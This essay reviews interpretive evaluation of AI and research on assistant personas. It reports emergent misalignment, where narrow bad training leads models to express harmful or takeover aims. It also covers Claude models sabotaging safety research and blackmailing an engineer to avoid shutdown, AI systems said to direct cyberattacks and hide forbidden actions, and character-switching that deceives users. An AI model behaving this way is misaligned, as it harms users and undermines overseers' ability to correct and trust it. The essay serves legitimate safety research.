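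- **Benchmarks should include people.** Evaluators should study what a person and a model do together, because harms such as manipulation and overreliance may not show up when the model is tested alone.
- **Benchmarks should measure cultural context.** Evaluators should ask how and why a reply suits its setting. One existing benchmark compares the social norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos.

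Kommers and colleagues did not run an evaluation, but their principles imply a procedure for one. Evaluators would choose real settings, recruit people who know those settings, and ask them to talk with the model and explain their judgments. The evaluators would then follow the hermeneutic circle, comparing individual conversations with the pattern across all of them and using that pattern to choose which conversations to examine next.

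### A funeral question, marked twice

A language model might be asked, "My grandfather died this morning. How soon should we hold the funeral?" The person writing the answer key has a typical English family in mind and enters "in two or three weeks". But the question could come from a family in Leeds with no religion, a Muslim family in nearby Bradford, or an Akan family in Kumasi, Ghana. Muslims traditionally bury the dead as soon as possible, often within a day. Akan families may wait weeks or months while relatives prepare and travel.

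Three models give different replies. The first repeats the key. The second recommends a burial within a day if possible. The third explains that customs vary widely, asks where the family is and what tradition it follows, and adds that a family that needs a quick burial should ring a funeral director now. The key gives each reply 1 or 0, and judges from each community then rate it from 0 to 10 (the ratings are invented):

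| Reply | Fixed key | Leeds | Bradford | Kumasi | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In two or three weeks" | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4.7 |
| "Within a day if possible" | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Explains and asks | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |

The key gives full marks to a reply that could make the Bradford family miss the time for a proper burial, and no marks to the reply with the highest average. But the average doesn't show that the third reply comes second in both Leeds and Bradford, so an evaluator should also report the separate ratings.

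The judges' reasons are as useful as their numbers. One Bradford judge might complain that a grieving family has no time for questions, while another might be glad that the model did not guess the family's religion from a surname. A second turn would reveal more than a benchmark with one question and one answer. Suppose the family replies that they are Muslim and that the doctor has reported the death to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. A good reply would advise them to tell the coroner's office that they want a quick burial, and to ask whether a scan could replace a surgical examination.

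Writing three answer keys, one for each family, would take little work and would catch most of the errors. But someone first has to notice that the families need different answers, and whoever wrote the original key did not. Interpretive evaluation is most useful for finding such differences, and ordinary keys can then record many of them.

### Principles and the cases they leave open

Developers face a similar difficulty when they train an assistant to follow principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". In the funeral case, helpfulness might favor answering directly, while respect for the family's customs favors asking a question. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) uses hermeneutics to argue that someone must always decide how a general principle applies to a case, so adding more principles doesn't remove the need for judgment.

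Razeghi draws on a study by Buyl and colleagues of the comparisons that developers use in post-training. In each comparison, an annotator marks one of two answers as better. The relevant principles all favored the same answer in some comparisons, but in a large share they conflicted or gave no clear guidance, so the annotator had to use judgment. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the principles favored the same answer. The data record only which answer was preferred, so a developer can't use them to tell whether annotators regularly put helpfulness ahead of safety.

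Razeghi also points out a weakness in tests that use answers written in advance. A model may rate the careful reply above the guess whenever it sees both, yet guess when it has to write its own reply. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes reply y in actual use, μ(y) the share of such replies in the test set, and L(y) a rating from 0 for a good reply to 1 for a failure. A standard bound limits how far the failure rate in use can differ from the one in the test set:

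|Σ π(y)L(y) − Σ μ(y)L(y)| ≤ ½ Σ |π(y) − μ(y)|

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance*, which measures how much the two sets of replies differ. If half the replies in the test set are questions about the family's tradition and half are guesses, and every guess counts as a failure, the test failure rate is 50%. If the model guesses 90% of the time in use, its failure rate there is 90%. Both sides of the formula then equal 0.4, so the test's error is as large as the bound allows.

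The remedy is to judge replies the model has written itself, in conditions close to actual use. An engineer could reach that conclusion without reading Gadamer. Hermeneutics contributes more to the earlier part of the argument, by explaining why no list of principles will settle every case in advance.

### Reading with a machine

In the September paper on co-interpretation, Razeghi turns from the model to its users. The main worry is *interpretive misplacement*, in which a user treats a model's fluent reading of a text as the text's settled meaning, without knowing which sources and assumptions produced it. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot whether a law that bans "vehicles" from a park applies to electric scooters. Lawyers who stick to the ordinary meaning of the words may say that it does, while others may look at the law's purpose and conclude that it was meant to keep out cars.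 If the chatbot gives only one of these answers, it leaves out the disagreement.

Razeghi's remedy is an *artificial horizon*, a written statement of the limits the system works within. For a legal assistant, it would list the jurisdiction, the courts, the period, the method of interpretation and the authorities the system accepts. Users could see this statement and switch to another, and the system would log every change. An assistant for reading scripture would state which denomination and commentaries it follows, and could show another tradition's reading beside the first. Unlike Gadamer's horizons, artificial horizons are explicit, so users can dispute them.

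For decisions that are hard to reverse, Razeghi proposes a five-step *Hermeneutic Safety Loop*. A city that wanted to fine scooter riders in its parks could use it as follows:

1. The city's lawyers and the AI system draw up several readings of the law.
2. They record the values and assumptions behind each reading, such as how much danger to walkers is acceptable.
3. The system compares the readings and links each one to its evidence.
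4. The lawyers choose a reading but keep the objections to it on record.
5. A named official authorizes the fines, and the log states what would lead the city to withdraw them.

Razeghi suggests six criteria for judging such work. Evaluators would check whether claims fit the whole, and whether the system points out ambiguities, offers more than one defensible reading, ties each claim to a passage, and finds and fixes faults in its own draft. They would also check whether users can challenge and change the result. Researchers already have partial tests for several of these criteria, such as sets of deliberately ambiguous questions.

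The legal and scriptural assistants are designs, and Razeghi reports no experiment with either. The loop is also vulnerable to a danger the paper describes, *false transparency*, in which a system produces long explanations that look open but that nobody can really check. An official who receives a forty-page log may sign it unread. The loop also depends on people having time to deliberate, so it suits a city council better than an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. Someone would have to decide in advance which of the agent's actions are serious enough to wait for a signature.

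### Slow judges who disagree

In *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026) carried out an interpretive evaluation using five collections of 50 to 800 survey comments about work. Human analysts read each collection and summarized it in three themes, and two language models, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, did the same. The researchers then listed the concepts in each summary and compared them with the analysts' interpretation. A summary with three of the four expected concepts and one invented concept scores 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6.

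The human summaries scored between 0.86 and 1.00, and the models' between 0.35 and 0.76. Both models scored lowest on the collection of 100 comments. Sonnet 3.5's summary of that collection beat the human one on automatic measures of similarity to the original comments, but scored only 0.35 for its concepts, against 0.86 for the human summary. A company choosing between the two by the automatic scores would therefore have picked the one that misrepresented its employees.

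The comparison favors the people, though, because human analysts also supplied the standard. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that this standard reflects one situated way of reading, yet to get a number they had to treat one group's interpretation as the answer key. The two models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Keeping several interpretations means dealing with judges who disagree. Statisticians often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

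κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge accepts 70 of 100 replies and they agree on 74, chance alone would give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.42, or about 0.38, which is much less impressive than 74% sounds.

A low kappa may mean that the judges were careless or that they have different values. Evaluators can partly distinguish the two by calculating kappa within each community as well as between communities. If the Bradford judges agree with one another but not with those in Leeds, the disagreement is a finding about culture, and averaging the judgments would hide it. If the Bradford judges also disagree among themselves, the evaluators need to read the judges' reasons.

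Human interpretation takes time. If twelve judges each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 conversations, they need 2,000 hours in total, about a year's work for one full-time employee. A computer can check 1,000 answers against a key in seconds, and a developer may replace the model before the judges have finished. Another language model could judge the conversations faster, but it might share the prejudgements that the evaluators wanted to find. A sensible compromise would be to have people interpret a small sample, especially where mistakes would be serious, and to write new automatic tests for the failures they find.

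### Bringing humanists into AI research

In an October 2024 talk (abstract in New Savanna's *Ted Underwood*, 2024), Underwood argued that AI researchers already know they need help from the humanities and are looking for it. He thought the harder problem was creating institutions where humanists and computer scientists could work as partners, which several funders have since tried to do.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, leads a program with the University of Edinburgh and a government research council. *Doing AI Differently* describes the program's aim as bringing humanists into the design of AI, rather than asking them to comment on finished products. In March 2025 the program held a workshop with experts from 62 organizations, and more than 50 scholars wrote its white paper. *Computational Hermeneutics*, published in a journal in February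 2026, came from the same circle of researchers. Its senior author, Drew Hemment, directs the program, and the institute helped fund the paper.

The program next held a "sandpit", a workshop in Montreal in February 2026 where researchers formed teams and developed proposals. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits* offers up to five grants from a total of £780,000 for British teams and 1 million Canadian dollars for Canadian ones. The teams must produce something usable, such as a benchmark of interpretive depth or a way to train a model to represent several perspectives. They had to start by October 1, 2026 and must finish by spring 2028. By late 2026, the program had produced a research agenda, a network of scholars and a theory of evaluation, but its funded projects had barely begun.

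Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, has spent more, awarding $11 million to 23 teams, or nearly $480,000 each on average, according to *Meredith Martin Awarded $450K HAVI Grant*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. Northwestern University's *Schmidt Sciences’ Humanities and AI Virtual Institute (HAVI)* lists two goals for the grant program, helping humanists make discoveries with AI and using ideas from the humanities to improve AI. The Princeton team will study meter in 336,180 English poems written since the year 900, which mainly serves the first goal. A project on AI for cultural and historical reasoning, which the literary scholar Andrew Piper describes in *Announcing a New Grant* (2025), is closer to the second.

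In January 2026 the foundation also announced short development projects for 11 teams. One team, listed in Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026), will use the limits of generative AI to study human storytelling. Most of these announcements describe the teams' plans, and it is too early to judge the results.

Elkins and Chun, the Kenyon College scholars who had an instructor grade GPT-3's essays in 2020, have worked more directly on safety. They have represented the Modern Language Association in the consortium of outside experts that the US government set up around its AI Safety Institute. In *Informed AI Regulation* (2024), they gave eight leading models ethical dilemmas in which the details of a situation might justify departing from a general principle. Only GPT-4 consistently produced a sophisticated ethical framework. Elkins and Chun also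 found a clear bias towards particular cultural norms, and authoritarian tendencies in many of the models. The models are now out of date, but anyone can give newer ones the same dilemmas.

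## Experiments on the assistant as a character, 2025 and 2026

Elkins and Chun's dilemmas showed how a model answers moral questions, but could not show why a model that answers well in one setting behaves badly in another. Marks and colleagues tried to explain this in February 2026 with the *persona selection model*. On this account, a language model learns from its training text to write as many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Anyone who wants to predict what the assistant will do in a new situation should therefore ask what sort of character it has become.

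Janus and others had held roughly this view for years, based mostly on the text GPT-3 produced. Stronger evidence came in 2025 and 2026, when researchers altered models' training or internal activity and measured how the character changed.

### What one flawed program implies

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when users asked about things unrelated to programming. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which built on the experiment, the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation presented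 as educational.

The educational version is the most informative. If training on flawed code were harmful to a model in itself, the reason for writing the code shouldn't matter. Marks and colleagues propose that each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, and that training makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

Bayes' rule, which gave the weights in the sum over authors, shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose the assistant is malicious with a probability of 3% and careful with a probability of 97% (all the numbers in this example are invented). A malicious assistant puts a flaw in 60% of its programs and a careful one in 1%. After one flawed program, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

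(0.03 × 0.60) / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.01) = 0.018 / 0.0277 ≈ 0.65

Now a user asks for ways to make money quickly. If the malicious character suggests a crime 40% of the time and the careful one 0.1% of the time, the chance of a criminal suggestion has risen from 1.3% to 26%, even though the program had nothing to do with money.

Suppose instead that the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class on security, and that both characters would have complied. Both are then equally likely to produce the flaw, so the probability of malice stays at 3%. Developers use this effect in *inoculation prompting*, where they rewrite the requests in the training data to ask openly for the bad behavior. Anthropic found that a Claude model trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, and that asking for the cheating during training prevented the sabotage. Marks and colleagues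 compare a child who learns to bully with one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

The same reasoning explains why a model that researchers had trained to use archaic names for birds said the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training on the old names had made the model more likely to answer as a nineteenth-century speaker would.

But the formula doesn't determine which characters to include, as Nardo had pointed out about the sum over authors. If we add a sloppy programmer with a starting probability of 20% who leaves a flaw in 30% of programs, and reduce the careful programmer's starting probability to 77%, one flawed program makes sloppiness the best explanation, at 70%, while malice gets only 21%. So the arithmetic can't predict by itself whether bad code will produce a malicious character or a sloppy one. Researchers had to look inside a model to find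 out which characters it had available.

### Villains and sarcasm in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, the GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

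Wang and colleagues got a similar effect by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which is too little information to specify a villainous character. They suggested that the training had drawn on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues used a tool similar to the one Anthropic's researchers used to study Claude's rhymes. It splits GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether its answers turned bad. They kept the ten with the greatest effect. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally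 questionable characters. Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior.

Almost all of the other nine features concern tone or genre, so they would make sense to a literary critic. They include sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, fan fiction about conflict, understatement and scathing reviews. Their activity also varied with the kind of bad advice used in training. Some of the training answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, while others were wrong in ways that few readers would notice. Absurd advice made the "sarcasm in fiction" feature more active, and the resulting models gave more satirical answers. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurd advice did, though this may be partly because the scoring treated satirical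 answers as incoherent and left them out.

A model can also start to become misaligned before its answers show it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 75% of the code had to be insecure, or 25% of the health advice wrong, before the model became even mildly misaligned. But the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the model still passed all the tests, so a developer monitoring the feature would have had an early warning.

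About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although the model trained on it still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. This quick repair fits the idea that training selects among existing characters, since the careful one was still available. But with the invented numbers, Bayes' rule would require about 27,000 clean programs to undo 6,000 flawed ones, because each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 60 and each clean one divides them by only about 2.5. Training evidently doesn't weigh examples as Bayes' rule does. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence is against treating training as only a Bayesian update.

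In work that Marks and colleagues describe, Chen and colleagues found similar structures in other models. These were directions in a model's activity, called *persona vectors*, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The "evil" direction could be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Prompting and training both shifted the model along these directions, which suggests that training can change an assistant in much the same way that a prompt does.

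In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where villainous personas in language models come from. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved open models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This suggests that such stories may have created the features, but a match between a text and a feature doesn't prove it.

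### The assistant among 275 roles

If post-training selects a character, researchers should be able to compare it with the other characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical figures to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was almost at the evaluators' end, beyond most of the consultants.

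Lu and colleagues defined the *assistant axis* as the assistant's average activity minus the average for all the other roles. When they pushed Alibaba's Qwen away from the assistant and told it that it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said it was a language model made by Alibaba. When they pushed the models further, the replies often became mystical and poetic.

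The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the assistant from helpful human professionals already described in the training text.

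Training had not fixed the assistant character firmly in place. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved steadily away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or whether AI is self-aware. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. People in a delusional spiral often talk to chatbots about these subjects, so the character may be least stable with the users who most need it to hold.

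When a model moves away from the assistant character, it can take on a bad character, though the distance does not determine which character appears. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was much more willing to help with a harmful request.

Lu and colleagues also tested a safeguard, *activation capping*, which stops the model from moving too far. If h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the software replaces h with

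h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the model's position along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. At a position of 7 the second term is zero and nothing changes. At a position of 3 the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and moves the model back to 5. Applied to several layers at once, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a bad character by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on four tests of ability. But capping can only return a model to its default character. If bad training has already made the default malicious, it would offer little protection.

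### Training on better stories

The persona selection model implies that developers could improve the assistant by giving it better characters to draw on. Many AIs in films and novels turn on people, and their influence on the assistant is sometimes obvious. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model gave making paperclips as the goal. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and nothing in Claude's post-training would have rewarded it.

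Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence directly by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and read about 500 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For the last two, they added millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in difficult situations behaved either badly or well. They then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action as an AI assistant. These are the shares of harmful choices before any post-training:

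| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the AIs in the good documents often consider a harmful action and then reject it, while the model trained on filtered text had hardly seen an AI face such a choice. A character who rejects a harmful action may therefore be a better example than one who never has to consider it.

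The advantage lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After the same post-training, the model trained on bad documents throughout also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to represent bad behavior clearly enough for later training to suppress it. But bad documents had a lasting harmful effect in some versions where the researchers added them only near the end of training.

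These results only partly address Hubinger's doubt that talking about AI's dangers substantially affects models. Filtering out such talk reduced harmful choices, but the filter also removed much other writing about AI. The added documents included news articles, textbook chapters and research papers as well as fiction, so the figures don't isolate the effect of stories. The good documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

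*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's own models a harder test. In its best-known scenario, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training, mostly ordinary chats, hadn't covered situations like this, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

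The researchers first tried to fix this by training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The persona selection model can account for the difference. An assistant that doesn't blackmail someone when it could may be decent, or it may just be focused on its task, so its stated reasons are much better evidence of good character than its restraint. Examples of the assistant giving thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas worked equally well with a small fraction of the text, even though the assistant faced no dilemma itself.

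Kutasov and colleagues also had models write stories about admirable AIs, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. The narration described what the character felt and how it reached its decisions, which a chat transcript can't easily do. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know which qualities of the stories matter. They emphasized psychological health, but any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well. They don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

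Such training doesn't always carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone there. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Lindsey wrote in December that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine models' internal activity to investigate such incidents and to anticipate how training will shape future models. If training only selected a character, good behavior should spread to new situations as easily as bad behavior spread from insecure code.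 Sometimes it does, as the advice examples showed. But an account that explains both the successes and the failures after the fact is of limited use to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues report an experiment that is hard to explain by the assistant's character alone. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose Claude's next task, with heads for a simple problem about dice and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with the sides reversed, it still favored the side that led to the task Claude prefers. The base model gave each side about 50%.

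The unfinished sentence is the user's, so a model that only predicted what people write should have treated the coin as fair. Marks and colleagues give several possible explanations. The assistant's preferences may have influenced everything the model writes, including other people's lines. The model may have acquired preferences of its own. Or it may have learned to continue texts in which events turn out as the assistant would like. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

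They describe the possibilities with two images. In one, the model is a *shoggoth*, an alien monster from horror fiction, which wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. In the other, the model is an operating system that runs the assistant as a program and has no aims. Outside conversations, Claude models mostly continue text as a base model would, which is evidence against the shoggoth view, though the coin result suggests that the operating system isn't perfectly neutral either.

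A third possibility, simpler and in some ways more troubling, is that the model switches between characters. If a company trains its assistant to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to write a character, Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. But it might instead learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character called Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, but the user is still deceived, and testing each character for honesty would reveal nothing wrong. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that makes the switch a *router*.

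Marks and colleagues also worry about *narrative agency*, in which the story determines what happens to the assistant. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a mild chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, a soldier doesn't know that his captors have programmed him to kill. A model that has learned such plots might write an assistant that is sincerely helpful for a long time and then turns bad because that is how the story goes. Examining the assistant's intentions beforehand would not reveal this, because the assistant doesn't plan to turn bad. They attribute the danger to an implicit author, or to the narrative itself, but present no experiment that shows it happening.

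More reinforcement learning could make characters a less complete explanation of how models behave. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games, so goal-directed behavior can arise without a character. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account getting worse during 2025, when companies greatly increased post-training, but they don't rule out that it will.

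### What literary theory could predict

Underwood had discussed the assistant's personality well before most of these experiments. In a June 2024 blog post, *Should artificial intelligence be person-shaped?*, he admitted that talk of AI personhood and alignment used to strike him as "verging on woo". He was responding partly to Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic. Askell had argued that a personality gives a model flexible principles for new situations and reminds users that the model can be wrong. Underwood found this persuasive, though he noted that companies also have commercial reasons to make their products seem human.

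Critics have long thought of an author's personality as a mask, and he suggested that everyone's personality is one. Culture shapes people, and the independence they project is mostly a fiction, "but it's also a necessary fiction", because people need it to reason about character and point of view. He wrote that one could label the monster in the shoggoth picture "language" and its mask "personality".

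Underwood agrees with Marks and colleagues that a fictional personality can be worth taking seriously, but they mean different things by this. Underwood means that people need the fiction to interpret one another and perhaps their machines. The experiments show that it also has effects inside the machine. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona, GPT-4o gave worse advice, regardless of what its readers believed about personality. Underwood's account gives no reason to expect this specific result.

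It does give a reason to distrust an assistant that seems to have no personality. He mentions a science fiction novel in which devices that look neutral turn out to be steering their owners. Booth had been just as suspicious of novelists who seemed neutral. Marks and colleagues conclude, more specifically, that if developers train an assistant to deny having emotions, the model may represent it as a character who is hiding them and is therefore willing to lie. For the same reason, they would rather have an assistant say that it can't reveal its instructions than pretend not to have any, which is advice a literary critic could also have given.

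Booth's *implied author* applies more directly to Alice and Bob. Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, doesn't know what Holmes has noticed. He never lies, but Conan Doyle misleads the reader by choosing him as narrator. Critics are used to asking who arranged a story so that a particular person tells a particular part of it. An evaluator who did the same would check whether each answer is sincere and also whether the model's knowledge disappears on certain subjects. This check is useful, but Marks and colleagues' own example already leads to it.

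Booth also introduced the *unreliable narrator*, whose account readers learn to doubt because other details in the book contradict it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation of how it added two numbers is a simple case. Another possible case comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The concept describes both results well but did not predict either. Researchers who compare a model's explanations with its internal activity also have better evidence than a novel's reader does.

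A reader who recognizes a genre expects certain events, and Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail is a claim about genre. A critic could make it more precise by using Chekhov's advice not to hang a loaded gun on the wall unless someone is going to fire it. In the blackmail test, the engineer's affair is the gun, since it is in the emails only because the AI might use it. Researchers could therefore hide the affair among twenty other secrets of no use to the AI, after confirming that the model can still find it when asked. The extra secrets should make blackmail less frequent if the model is completing a plot, but should make little difference if it is trying to avoid being shut down. A similar experiment could test narrative agency by placing the same temptation at the beginning, middle and end of a long task and checking whether misconduct is more common where a plot would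 normally turn.

Irony is the clearest case where critics could have predicted a result before the experiment. Anyone who has taught Swift's "A Modest Proposal", which recommends eating the children of the poor, knows that outrageous advice suggests a satirist, while plausible bad advice suggests a fool or a villain. Wang and colleagues found much the same difference between models trained on absurd answers and models trained on subtly wrong ones. Researchers have also prevented emergent misalignment by having the user ask for the bad answer or by giving it an educational purpose. A further experiment could present the bad advice as a humor magazine column, without anyone asking for it. If genre affects what a text implies about its speaker, this should also help, and the assistant might become more sarcastic but should not become more malicious.
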